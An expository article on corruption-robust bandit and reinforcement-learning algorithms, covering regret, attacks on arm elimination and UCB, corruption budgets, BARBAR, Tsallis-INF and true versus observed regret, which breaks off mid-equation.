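# Threat models for reward and transition corruption in bandits and reinforcement learning

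## Bandits, Markov decision processes and what an adversary can change

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and sees the reward for that action only. The name refers to a gambler choosing which of a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits" in American slang, to play next. Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes later uses of bandit algorithms in placing advertisements, laying out websites and routing packets through networks. Reinforcement learning is the wider setting in which an action also changes the situation the learner faces next.

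Most of the theory assumes that the learner sees the reward the environment produced, but in practice someone may have a motive to alter it. The leading example in Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, is click fraud. An advertising platform earns money when visitors click on ads, and it learns the click probabilities by showing ads. A bot can keep making searches that bring up a particular ad and never click on it. The ad then looks worthless, so the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. The paper's other main example is a service that recommends restaurants and learns from reviews, some of which rivals have faked. In both cases nearly all the data are genuine, and the hope is that a little corrupted data does only a little harm. Whether a learner can guarantee that depends on the threat model, the exact statement of what the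 adversary (the person or process that alters the data) can do.

### Arms, gaps and regret

In the stochastic bandit there are K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know, and every pull of the arm yields an independent draw from that distribution. Write μ* for the largest mean. The gap of an arm is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the amount the learner loses on average by pulling a once instead of the best arm. Regret adds these losses up. In the notation of Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, if the learner pulls arm a_t in round t, and pulls arm a a total of n_T(a) times, then

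$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t) = \sum_a \Delta(a)\, n_T(a).$$

If two ads have click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 (unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple), the gap is 0.2, and a platform that shows the worse ad 500 times has a regret of 100 clicks. A learner that does not improve has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

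Regret bounds usually leave out constants. Once T is large, O(log T) means at most some constant times log T, and Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T. Õ(√T) is like O(√T) but also ignores logarithmic factors.

The adversarial bandit model does not assume that rewards come from distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as a rigged casino whose owner sets each machine's payout in every round to any value from 0 to 1, possibly out of malice. Since the arms have no mean rewards, regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm with the highest total over the whole game. Corruption lies between the stochastic and adversarial models because the rewards are drawn from fixed distributions, but an adversary then changes some of them.

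### Arm elimination and how to fool it

The simplest good algorithm for stochastic rewards pulls all arms in turn and drops an arm once the data show that it is worse than another. "Show" has a precise meaning here. After n pulls of an arm, the average of its rewards lies within

$$r = \sqrt{2\log T / n}$$

of the true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray. The interval from the average minus r to the average plus r is the arm's confidence interval. When the top of one arm's interval falls below the bottom of another's, the algorithm eliminates the lower arm and never pulls it again.

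Slivkins derives the regret bound as follows. Suppose every average lies within its r of the true mean, which holds for all arms and rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Then the algorithm cannot eliminate the best arm. A worse arm survives only while its interval overlaps that of the best arm, which implies Δ ≤ 4r. Substituting the formula for r and solving for n gives n ≤ 32 log T / Δ². Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most 32 log T / Δ, which is O(log T / Δ). A smaller gap makes this bound larger, since two similar arms take longer to tell apart. For the two ads and a million rounds, the bound is about 2,200 clicks, and squaring the number of rounds to a trillion only doubles it.

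All of this assumes that each reward is drawn from its arm's own distribution. Suppose an adversary makes the better ad return a reward of 0 and the worse ad a reward of 1 whenever the platform tries them at the start. After n pulls of each, the averages are 0 and 1, and the algorithm eliminates the better ad as soon as r drops below one half. With T equal to one million, this takes 111 pulls of each ad, or 222 rounds. The adversary has to change only about 133 of these rewards, because the rest would have had the desired value anyway. It does nothing in the remaining 999,778 rounds, while the platform keeps showing the worse ad. The total regret is almost exactly 200,000, about what it would be if the platform had never shown the better ad.

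The adversary needs about 16 log T rounds, which grows at the same rate as the regret bound that the attack breaks. Lykouris and colleagues state more generally that corrupting the first O(log T) steps is enough to make the algorithm discard the best arm. The algorithm then never pulls that arm again, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A repaired algorithm has to keep collecting that evidence. For instance, the algorithm in Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, works in increasingly long epochs and, in each one, pulls even the bad-looking arms a few times.

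Algorithms that never permanently eliminate an arm are vulnerable too. UCB (for "upper confidence bound") pulls whichever arm has the highest upper end to its interval, so it always returns to a neglected arm eventually. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) constructs an attack that makes UCB pull an arm of the attacker's choosing in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with total changes of order log T. The attacker sees which arm the learner has pulled and, without needing to know the means, lowers the reward whenever that arm is not the target. The total change stays small because the learner rarely pulls another arm once the target looks best. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a total change proportional to T, since the attacker would have to intervene in nearly every round. The same approach works against ε-greedy, an algorithm that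 usually pulls the arm with the best average and occasionally a random one, provided the random pulls become rarer at the usual rate of 1/t.

Sébastien Bubeck notes in the blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* that a learner with logarithmic regret pulls clearly inferior arms only about log T times, and that the classical algorithms that achieve this can suffer regret linear in T after even a very brief departure from independent draws. These algorithms are efficient because they settle important questions on little data, so an adversary needs to falsify only a small amount of data to mislead them.

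### EXP3, which assumes nothing about the rewards

At the other extreme, a learner designed for adversarial rewards has to randomize. Define loss as 1 minus reward, and suppose there are two arms. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary can simulate it and, in every round, assign a loss of 1 to the arm the learner is about to pull and 0 to the other. The learner's total loss over T rounds is then T. The two arms' losses also add up to T, so the better arm's total loss is at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

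EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", avoids this by drawing its arm from a probability distribution. It then estimates the pulled arm's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of pulling that arm, and every other arm's loss as 0. An arm with loss 0.8 and probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.8. EXP3 then gives arm i a new probability proportional to exp(−η L_i), where L_i is the sum of the arm's estimated losses so far and η is a small learning rate. With η = √(2 ln K / (TK)), Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the expected loss exceeds that of any fixed arm by at most √(2TK ln K), whatever the rewards.

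The attack on the two ads shows why EXP3 is hard to attack successfully. For a million rounds, η is about 0.0008. After 222 rounds of faked rewards, the better ad's estimated loss is on average 222 higher than the other's, which lowers its probability of being shown from 0.5 to about 0.45. The platform still shows it nearly half the time, and uncorrupted rewards reduce the difference by an average of 0.2 per round. After about 1,100 more rounds, the better ad again has the lower estimated loss.

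The same caution leads to higher regret over long horizons when no adversary is present. For two arms and a million rounds, the EXP3 bound is about 1,700, slightly better than the 2,200 from the rather loose elimination bound above. At a trillion rounds, the EXP3 bound is 1.7 million and the elimination bound is 4,400. A learner that assumes nothing about the rewards cannot guarantee much better than EXP3, since Slivkins shows that even with purely stochastic rewards, every algorithm has regret Ω(√(KT)) on some instance. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound because the difficult instances have gaps Δ of about √(K/T), which makes log T / Δ of order √T or more.

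Some algorithms achieve both logarithmic regret when rewards are stochastic and regret of order √(KT) when they are arbitrary. According to Bubeck's post, Zimmert and Seldin found that a relative of EXP3 from 2009 already had this property. These two guarantees do not settle how well a learner does when its data are stochastic apart from a hundred fake clicks. Lykouris and colleagues introduced their corruption model for this intermediate case, aiming for regret that rises gradually with the amount of tampering.

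### States, transitions and episodes

Unlike in a bandit, an action in a Markov decision process (MDP) can affect the learner's later options. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard episodic form, in which each episode lasts H steps and H is called the horizon. At each step the learner observes the current state x, takes an action a, receives a random reward and moves to a new state drawn from a transition distribution p(x, a). The next episode begins from a fresh starting state.

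A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for each state and step. Its value V^π is the expected sum of rewards over one episode. If V* is the value of the best policy and the learner follows π_k in episode k, then regret is the sum of V* − V^{π_k} over all episodes. As in bandits, each action has a gap, which in a given state and step is the value lost by taking that action once and then playing optimally. A bandit is the special case with a single state and H = 1.

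Treating every policy as an arm and running a bandit algorithm is generally infeasible. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are A^{SH} deterministic policies. Ten states, two actions and five steps give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The learner instead has to estimate rewards and transitions and compute a policy from them, so the adversary can attack the transitions as well as the rewards.

In a two-step treatment, drug A brings a patient into remission with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.5; at the second step, remission earns a reward of 1 and continued illness earns 0. The drugs' values are therefore 0.9 and 0.5, and drug B's gap is 0.4. If some patients on drug A secretly do not take it and stay ill, the learner may conclude that drug B is better. Every recorded reward is still accurate, since ill patients earn 0, and only the transitions are wrong. Lykouris and colleagues'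 reinforcement-learning paper includes patients who do not follow their prescriptions among its examples of such outliers, along with click fraud and attacks on agents in computer games. As in bandits, all the corruption may occur in the first episodes, which standard algorithms rely on for exploration.

### One round, step by step

A single round of a bandit with an adversary runs as follows.

1. The learner computes a probability for each arm from its past observations.
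2. The environment draws a true reward for every arm.
3. First opening for an adversary: it may replace the reward of any arm. It can know the true rewards and the learner's probabilities, but no arm has come up yet.
4. The learner draws an arm.
5. Second opening: an adversary placed here sees which arm the learner drew and what it truly paid, and changes that one reward.
6. The learner observes the reward of the arm it drew, altered or not, and nothing about the other arms.

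Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme put their adversary at step 3, as do Gupta and colleagues. Jun and colleagues put theirs at step 5. The later position is realistic in large systems, where one component selects the arm, another collects the reward and a third updates the policy. The data can change when the system joins the reward to the arm or passes the pair on for the update. In an MDP the round repeats H times per episode, and each time the environment also draws a next state, which the adversary may tamper with in the same way. In the 2019 MDP model, the adversary acts once per episode. It sees the policy the learner has committed to, which may be randomized, and then decides whether to replace the whole process for that episode with another of its choosing.

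To prove anything about such a game, a theorist has to settle six matters.

The amount of corruption needs some limit, because an adversary that can replace every reward with a coin flip leaves nothing to learn from. The usual limits are a corruption budget, which caps the total corruption over all T rounds, and a cap on the fraction of observations that are corrupted.

A limit on corruption is hard to interpret without a rule for counting it. Suppose the adversary in the ad example acts at step 3 and, to be safe, prepares fake rewards for both ads in each of the 222 rounds. The total is about 186 if we count the largest change prepared in each round, but about 133 if we count only changes to the reward of the ad that the platform then showed. MDPs allow other ways of counting, such as treating each corrupted episode as one unit however much of it the adversary changed.

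The adversary's information also matters. It may have to fix all its corruptions before the game begins, or it may be able to react to the learner's past choices. It may or may not know the arms' true mean rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that the attack is easy for an adversary who knows them, because it can lower the rewards of every other arm just enough to make the target the best arm in the observed data.

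Adversaries also differ in whether they act at step 3 or step 5. Randomizing protects the learner only at step 3, because the adversary must then commit without knowing which arm will be drawn. The paper *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) uses the common labels "weak" for an adversary that commits before the draw and "strong" for one that waits until after it. The paper considers a strong adversary that also sees the true reward and has a limited budget whose size the learner knows.

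Whether the learner knows the corruption budget is a separate choice. A learner that knows the budget can widen its confidence intervals to allow for it, while one that doesn't must handle an unknown amount of corruption. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues (2020) with proving a gap between the two kinds of learner when the adversary acts after the draw.

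Finally, a threat model must specify which rewards are used to evaluate the learner. A fake review changes the reward that a restaurant recommendation service observes but not the quality of the dinner, so it makes sense to judge the service by true rewards. Building work next door, another example in Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, also causes a departure from the restaurant's usual pattern, but it makes the dinner worse, so the service observes the reward its customers actually got.

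## A total corruption budget

Lykouris and colleagues limit the adversary with a single number. In each round they compare every arm's true reward with the reward the adversary has prepared for it and take the largest difference. Adding these over the whole game gives

$$C_{\max} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{a} |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)|,$$

where r_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t and r̃_t(a) is what the learner would observe if it pulled that arm. The adversary can spend the budget all at once or spread it out, and it can react to the learner's earlier choices, but it has to prepare each round's changes before the learner draws an arm. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a round costs at most 1, however many arms the adversary alters. Write C for C_max where no confusion is possible.

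### Other ways to count

Suppose an adversary prepares the following changes to two arms, A and B.

| Round | True rewards (A, B) | Prepared rewards (A, B) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Here C_max is 2.5. A simpler measure is the number of corrupted rounds, which is 3. Gupta and colleagues use it when they score the learner only on the uncorrupted rounds. The number of corrupted rounds is never smaller than C_max, so a regret bound that grows with C_max still holds if that number replaces C_max. A bound that grows with the number of corrupted rounds may not hold if C_max replaces that number, because C_max can be much smaller. For example, an adversary that lowers a reward by 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds has a C_max of only 10. For clicks, where every reward is 0 or 1, the two measures are equal.

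The total change to arm a, written C(a), is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Let a* denote the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues show that the term for arm a in their regret bound can use the larger of C(a) and C(a*) instead of C_max, because the proof compares each arm only with the best one. This helps if the adversary raises the reward of a different bad arm by 1 in each of 100 rounds, which makes C_max 100 but each C(a) only 1. If the adversary concentrates on the best arm, this doesn't help, since C(a*) appears in every term.

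In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025), the adversary shifts the arms' means before the environment draws the reward, and each round uses an amount of budget equal to the largest shift in any mean. Replacing one fair coin with another therefore uses no budget, whereas under C_max it uses half a unit per round on average, because the two coins land differently half the time. A shift in the mean is never larger than the average change in the realized reward, so the same budget allows at least as much corruption as it does under C_max. The attack on the two ads in the previous section moved their means from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0 and 1, which uses 0.6 units per round, or about 133 over 222 rounds, compared with about 186 under C_max.

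The budget can also be a fixed cap or a random quantity. Lykouris and colleagues call an instance C-corrupted if the total stays at or below C in every run. Gupta and colleagues let C be the total corruption the adversary actually uses, which is random because the adversary reacts to random rewards and draws. Suppose the adversary attacks the two ads only if the platform shows the better one in round 1, which it does half the time. The cap is 222, one unit for each round of the attack. The realized total is 0 in half the runs and averages about 93. A bound in terms of the realized total gives the runs without an attack the same guarantee as if there were no adversary. The corresponding bound on expected regret contains the average, E[C]. A learner that needs C as an input can only use a cap.

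### Why C units move an average by at most C/n

Suppose the learner has pulled an arm n times. Write the i-th observed reward as s_i + c_i, where s_i is the true reward and c_i is the change. The observed average is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

Each |c_i| is at most the largest change the adversary prepared in that round, so the |c_i| sum to at most C. The right-hand term therefore lies between −C/n and C/n, no matter when the corruption occurs. As before, the average of the true rewards almost always lies within r = √(2 log T / n) of the mean μ, so the observed average almost always lies within r + C/n of μ.

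A learner that knows a cap C can therefore repair arm elimination by extending each confidence interval by C/n in both directions. The best arm's upper bound is then at least μ*, and any other arm's lower bound is at most that arm's mean, which is no larger than μ*. No other arm's lower bound can exceed the best arm's upper bound, so the algorithm never drops the best arm.

In the two-ad example with a cap of 222 and a million rounds, the attack ends after 111 showings of each ad. At that point the widened intervals extend 2.5 either way instead of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps both ads. Genuine clicks then gradually outweigh the fake ones. After about 7,400 showings of each ad, the averages are typically 0.591 and 0.409 and each interval extends 0.091 either way, so the algorithm drops the worse ad. The regret is about 1,500 clicks, compared with 200,000 for the unprotected algorithm.

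Even if nobody attacks, the algorithm with widened intervals typically needs to show each ad about 6,400 times before it drops the worse one, compared with about 2,800 times with ordinary intervals. The cap of 222 therefore raises the regret from about 550 clicks to about 1,300.

In general, a worse arm survives only while Δ ≤ 4(r + C/n). Once n exceeds both 128 log T / Δ² and 8C/Δ, r and C/n are each below Δ/8, so the algorithm eliminates the arm. Each pull loses Δ, so the regret from that arm is about 128 log T / Δ or 8C, whichever is larger. The theorem in Lykouris and colleagues has C/Δ in place of C, but they remark that dividing by Δ is unnecessary here.

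### Regret of order C is unavoidable

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the learner does not know which is which. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary uses 1 unit of its corruption budget to lower the good arm's reward to 0, so the learner observes 0 whichever arm it pulls.

Let p_t be the probability that the learner pulls the left arm in round t. The observations don't depend on which arm is good, so p_t doesn't either. The expected regret over the C rounds is the sum of 1 − p_t if the left arm is good, and the sum of p_t if the right arm is good. These two sums add up to C, so at least one of them is C/2 or more. This bound holds even if the learner knows C and the adversary's whole plan.

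Lykouris and colleagues make this argument. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half in each of the first 2C rounds. This uses C of the corruption budget on average and causes an expected regret of C.

A smaller gap does not make the bound worse. If the arms' rewards are always (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, the adversary can move both to 1/2 using Δ/2 of its budget per round. The budget lasts for 2C/Δ rounds (if the game is that long), and a learner that cannot tell the arms apart incurs an average regret of Δ/2 per round, for a total of C. The adversary can therefore always turn a unit of corruption into about a unit of regret, but this argument gives no reason to expect 1/Δ units.

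Liu, Li and Li (2021) prove in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* that when the corruption budget C is random, any algorithm with near-optimal regret on uncorrupted data must incur a term of order E[C] in its expected regret.

### Subsampling

A learner that doesn't know C cannot widen its confidence intervals by C/n. The 2018 paper solves this by using only a random sample of the rounds, so that some of the data is almost clean.

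Its simplest version still assumes that C is known. The learner runs two copies of arm elimination, and in each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must choose its changes before this random choice, so on average the slow copy receives only 1/C of the corruption, or at most one unit. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is about 17 units, however large C is. The slow copy's confidence intervals therefore need to be widened only by order log T / n. Whenever the slow copy eliminates an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has not eliminated.

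If C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^{−ℓ}. Some layer is slow enough for the actual amount of corruption, and the learner does not need to know which one. Layer 8 is slow enough for the attack on the ads, which has 186 units of corruption. The learner uses that layer with probability 1/256 in each round, so the layer receives less than one unit on average. When the learner eliminates an arm in one layer, it also eliminates that arm in all faster layers.

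The drawback is that the slow layers take a long time to eliminate bad arms. A layer needs on the order of log T / Δ² pulls of a bad arm to eliminate it. If the learner uses that layer once every C rounds, and the layer rotates through K arms, elimination takes about KC log T / Δ² rounds. A faster layer that corruption has misled may pull the bad arm in nearly all of those rounds, losing Δ per pull, so the regret is of order KC log T / Δ. In the example with two ads, a layer that the learner uses once in 200 rounds needs at least 2,800 showings of each ad, which takes about 1.1 million rounds and is too slow to help in a game of a million rounds.

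### BARBAR and repeated re-testing

Gupta and colleagues avoid most of this penalty with BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), the algorithm mentioned earlier that keeps pulling arms that look bad. Epoch m runs as follows.

1. Each arm gets a planned number of pulls, n_i = λ / D_i². Here D_i is the estimate of the arm's gap from the previous epoch (1 at the start), and λ is a large constant times a logarithmic factor.
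2. The length of the epoch, N, is the sum of these numbers. In every round the learner draws arm i with probability n_i / N.
3. At the end, the learner computes each arm's average reward from this epoch alone and uses the averages to estimate the gaps again. No estimate may fall below 2^{−m}.

Re-testing bad arms adds little regret. An arm with gap Δ gets about λ/Δ² pulls per epoch, and there are at most log₂ T epochs, so re-testing it adds regret of order λ log T / Δ.

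The random order of pulls also protects the averages better than the C/n argument suggests. Suppose the learner plans to pull a certain arm in n = 100 of an epoch's N = 10,000 rounds, and the adversary has C = 100 units. If the adversary knew which rounds those were, it could put all its units there and move the arm's average by 1. Because it has to guess, only about one of its 100 corrupted rounds hits a pull of the arm, and the average moves by about 0.01, which is C/N instead of C/n. An after-choice adversary would not have to guess. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* points out that such an adversary can wait for the rare arm to be pulled and corrupt just those rounds, which multiplies the effect of each unit by the inverse of the arm's probability.

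This explains why the gap no longer divides C. To hide a gap of Δ in an epoch of N rounds, the adversary needs corruption of order ΔN. The limit on the estimates keeps the affected arm to at most about 4N pulls in the next epoch, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the extra regret is of the same order as the corruption. In later epochs, the remaining error in the gap estimates shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch, while the maximum number of pulls grows only by a factor of 4. The extra regret therefore halves each epoch and adds up to a constant multiple of the original amount. However, the adversary can hide the gaps of all the other arms at once by lowering the best arm's rewards, so the total is of order KC.

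### Putting numbers into the two bounds

Without constants, the 2018 and 2019 bounds on expected regret are

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT) \qquad\text{and}\qquad KC + \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta(a)} .$$

In the 2018 bound the budget multiplies the uncorrupted regret, and in the 2019 bound it is added. For two ads with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the two expressions have these values:

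| Corruption C | Multiplicative bound (2018) | Additive bound (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 2,450 | 1,070 |
| 200 | 30,000 | 1,450 |
| 2,000 | 291,000 | 5,050 |

Always showing the worse ad costs 200,000 clicks, so in the last row the multiplicative bound no longer guarantees anything.

These figures illustrate how the bounds grow, not what the algorithms would achieve. The constant in BARBAR's λ is 1,024, and with a failure probability of 1%, the first epoch lasts about 21,000 rounds. Over a million uncorrupted rounds, the published pseudocode would show the worse ad roughly 400,000 times, for a regret of about 80,000. Over a trillion rounds, the regret would be about 700,000 out of a possible 200 billion. The additive form is a clear theoretical improvement, but the published constants make it useful only over very long horizons.

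### The factor K

BARBAR's KC term exceeds the lower bound of order C by a factor of K, and Gupta and colleagues left open whether this gap could be closed. They also showed that BARBAR's regret can actually include the extra factor. Suppose one arm always gives reward 1 and the others give 0. After several normal epochs, in which BARBAR pulls mostly the good arm, the adversary lowers that arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch, which takes about C in total corruption. All the arms now look the same, so every gap estimate falls to its minimum. BARBAR then plans about as many pulls for each bad arm as for the good one, so the next epoch is roughly K times as long as it should be, and the learner spends nearly all of it on arms with reward 0.

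The weakness is that the adversary can lengthen the next epoch. *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) prevents this by letting a gap estimate fall by at most half from one epoch to the next. The number of planned pulls scales with the inverse square of the estimate, so it can at most quadruple. In the example, each bad arm goes from about λ pulls to at most 4λ, however long the corrupted epoch was. Gupta and colleagues had used the same rule, but only for a learner that already knows the best arm's mean.

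*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the length of every epoch in advance. The bad arms get about as many pulls as in BARBAR, and all the remaining rounds go to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. That arm may be the wrong one, but the adversary needs a lot of corruption to make it look best over a long epoch. According to Hu and Chen, *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses fixed lengths, but its bound is weaker when the arms have very different gaps. Hu and Chen present their result as the answer to the open question, as do Liu, Li and Li, although Xu and Li's 2021 bound for ordinary bandits already lacked the factor K.

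A different approach needs no epochs. The algorithm in Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, is the relative of EXP3 mentioned in the previous section. It keeps the same running totals L_i of estimated losses, but gives arm i the probability

$$p_i = \frac{4}{\eta^2 (L_i - x)^2},$$

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With uncorrupted data, after t rounds a bad arm's total exceeds the best arm's by about Δt. For a learning rate of η = 2/√t, this makes the arm's probability about 1/(Δ²t). Multiplying by Δ and summing over t gives a regret of about log T / Δ, without the extra logarithm in the bounds for BARBAR and its successors. If an adversary puts the best arm behind by C, genuine losses make up the difference at a rate of Δ per round. Recovery takes about C/Δ rounds, and a wrong pull loses Δ, so the damage is roughly C. (This is a heuristic; the proof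 goes through the regret measured in observed rewards and then adds a term of order C.)

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduces a logarithm in the observed-regret bound when C is large. This makes little difference for true regret, because the added term of order C is then larger than the term containing the logarithm.

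Two objections to Tsallis-INF are that its proof requires a single best arm and that the algorithm must solve an optimization problem in every round. Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that only this method of proof needs a single best arm. For ordinary bandits, the optimization problem amounts to finding the normalizing constant x, and they report that Newton's method finds it in very few iterations. The computational objection is stronger when the learner picks combinations of arms, the problem that Xu and Li mainly study.

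The resulting bounds, again without constants, are as follows. Δ_min is the smallest positive gap.

| Source | Corruption term | Remaining regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | KC | Σ log²(KT) / Δ(a) |
| Xu and Li | C | Σ log T · log(KT) / Δ(a) |
| Liu, Li and Li | C | K log² T / Δ_min |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | C | K log² T / Δ_min |
| Hu and Chen | C | Σ log T · log(KT) / Δ(a), plus a term that does not depend on T |
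| Zimmert and Seldin | C | Σ log T / Δ(a) |
| Liu, Wang and Fang | C / Δ_min | K log T / Δ_min |

The algorithm in the last row, SAMBA, directly adjusts the probability of choosing each arm after each reward, using only simple arithmetic. Liu, Wang and Fang call its bound asymptotically optimal, which is correct for the growth in C and T if the gaps stay fixed. However, the bound multiplies C by a factor of 1/Δ that the lower bound lacks, which makes the corruption term five times as large when the gap is 0.2. SAMBA also requires a step size below Δ_min/(μ* − Δ_min), and being sure of meeting this condition requires some prior knowledge of the gap.

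## Regret on true rewards and regret on observed rewards

Fake reviews and building work next door to a restaurant can produce identical data for a recommendation service, but only the building work makes dinner there worse. Whether the service has done well therefore depends on whether regret is measured on true or observed rewards, and some guarantees hold for only one of these measures.

### Three definitions

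As before, r_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t, r̃_t(a) is the reward the adversary has prepared, and a_t is the arm the learner pulls. Let U be the set of rounds in which the adversary changes nothing. The three kinds of regret are

$$R_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\big),$$

$$R_{\text{obs}} = \max_a \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\tilde r_t(a) - \tilde r_t(a_t)\big),$$

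$$R_{\text{clean}} = \max_a \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \in U} \big(r_t(a) - r_t(a_t)\big).$$

True regret is calculated from the original rewards, so every pull of a worse arm adds to it, even if the adversary made that arm look better. Observed regret uses the altered rewards for both the learner and the benchmark arm. Regret over uncorrupted rounds excludes the rounds in which the adversary altered rewards.

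To convert between true and observed regret, write c_t(a) for the change r̃_t(a) − r_t(a). In each round the observed difference between arm a and the learner's arm equals the true difference plus c_t(a) − c_t(a_t). Both changes are at most the largest change in that round, so over the whole game

$$|R_{\text{obs}} - R_{\text{true}}| \le 2C,$$

where C is again C_max (or its average, if the total is random). Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, states the conversion in this form. Lykouris and colleagues put the difference in performance at C, which is correct for the learner's own total reward, but the benchmark's total can shift by another C. The conversion needs C_max because the benchmark arm's altered reward enters observed regret even when the learner pulls something else. Regret over uncorrupted rounds differs from true regret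 by at most the number of corrupted rounds.

All three formulas take the average before picking the best arm, so they measure pseudo-regret. Realized regret instead uses the best arm in each run, chosen after the rewards are known. Suppose both arms are fair coins and the game lasts a million rounds. Pseudo-regret is zero because neither arm is better on average. But the higher of the two arms' totals averages about 500,280. No learner can predict which arm will have the higher total, so a learner averages 500,000 and its average realized regret is about 280.

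Luck matters less when one arm is clearly better. With a gap of 0.2, the better arm's total reward is 200,000 higher on average after a million rounds, and this lead typically varies by only about 700. Gupta and colleagues show that unless the gaps are tiny, a high-probability bound on the sum of the gaps also bounds realized regret, up to a logarithmic factor. If regret is measured on observed rewards, the bound grows by another term of order C.

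### Swapping two arms

The random swap from the lower bound of Gupta and colleagues shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the adversary swaps the rewards of 1 and 0 with probability one half in each of 2,000 rounds, for an expected corruption of 1,000. Both arms then look like fair coins, and the learner pulls each half the time. The table shows its average regret against the truly better arm, separately for the roughly 1,000 swapped and 1,000 unswapped rounds.

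| | Unswapped rounds | Swapped rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Observed regret | 500 | −500 | 0 |
| Regret over uncorrupted rounds | 500 | not counted | 500 |

In a swapped round, the bad arm displays a reward of 1, so a learner that pulls it instead of the good arm loses 1 in true reward but gains 1 in observed reward. A learner that pulled the bad arm in all 2,000 rounds would have a true regret of 2,000 and an observed regret of 0, a difference of exactly 2C. Its realized observed regret would average about 18, because one arm usually displays a few more ones than the other.

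This explains how EXP3 can guarantee regret of order √T however much the adversary changes the rewards. Its bound, about 1,700 for two arms and a million rounds, holds for any rewards, including altered ones, so it limits observed regret. If the adversary swaps the arms' rewards at random during the first 200,000 rounds, the expected corruption is 100,000 and the observed regret is still at most 1,700. But the true regret of any learner, including EXP3, is at least 100,000 for one of the two possible assignments of rewards to arms. No algorithm can therefore keep true regret at order √T for every amount of corruption. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same holds for regret over uncorrupted rounds. They also note that EXP3's observed regret stays low because large gains in the swapped rounds offset large losses in the unswapped ones.

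### How observed regret can grow like √C

EXP3's guarantee does not depend on the gap Δ, so it does not improve when there is little corruption. Zimmert and Seldin prove a bound for Tsallis-INF that does improve. With two arms, its observed regret is of order log T/Δ + √(C log T/Δ), and the algorithm does not need to know the amount of corruption C.

One describes the algorithm. Let w_t(i) be the probability with which Tsallis-INF pulls arm i in round t. Whatever the rewards are, and apart from a term that does not depend on the gaps, its observed regret satisfies

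$$R_{\text{obs}} \le B \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \ne a^*} \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_t(i)]}{t}},$$

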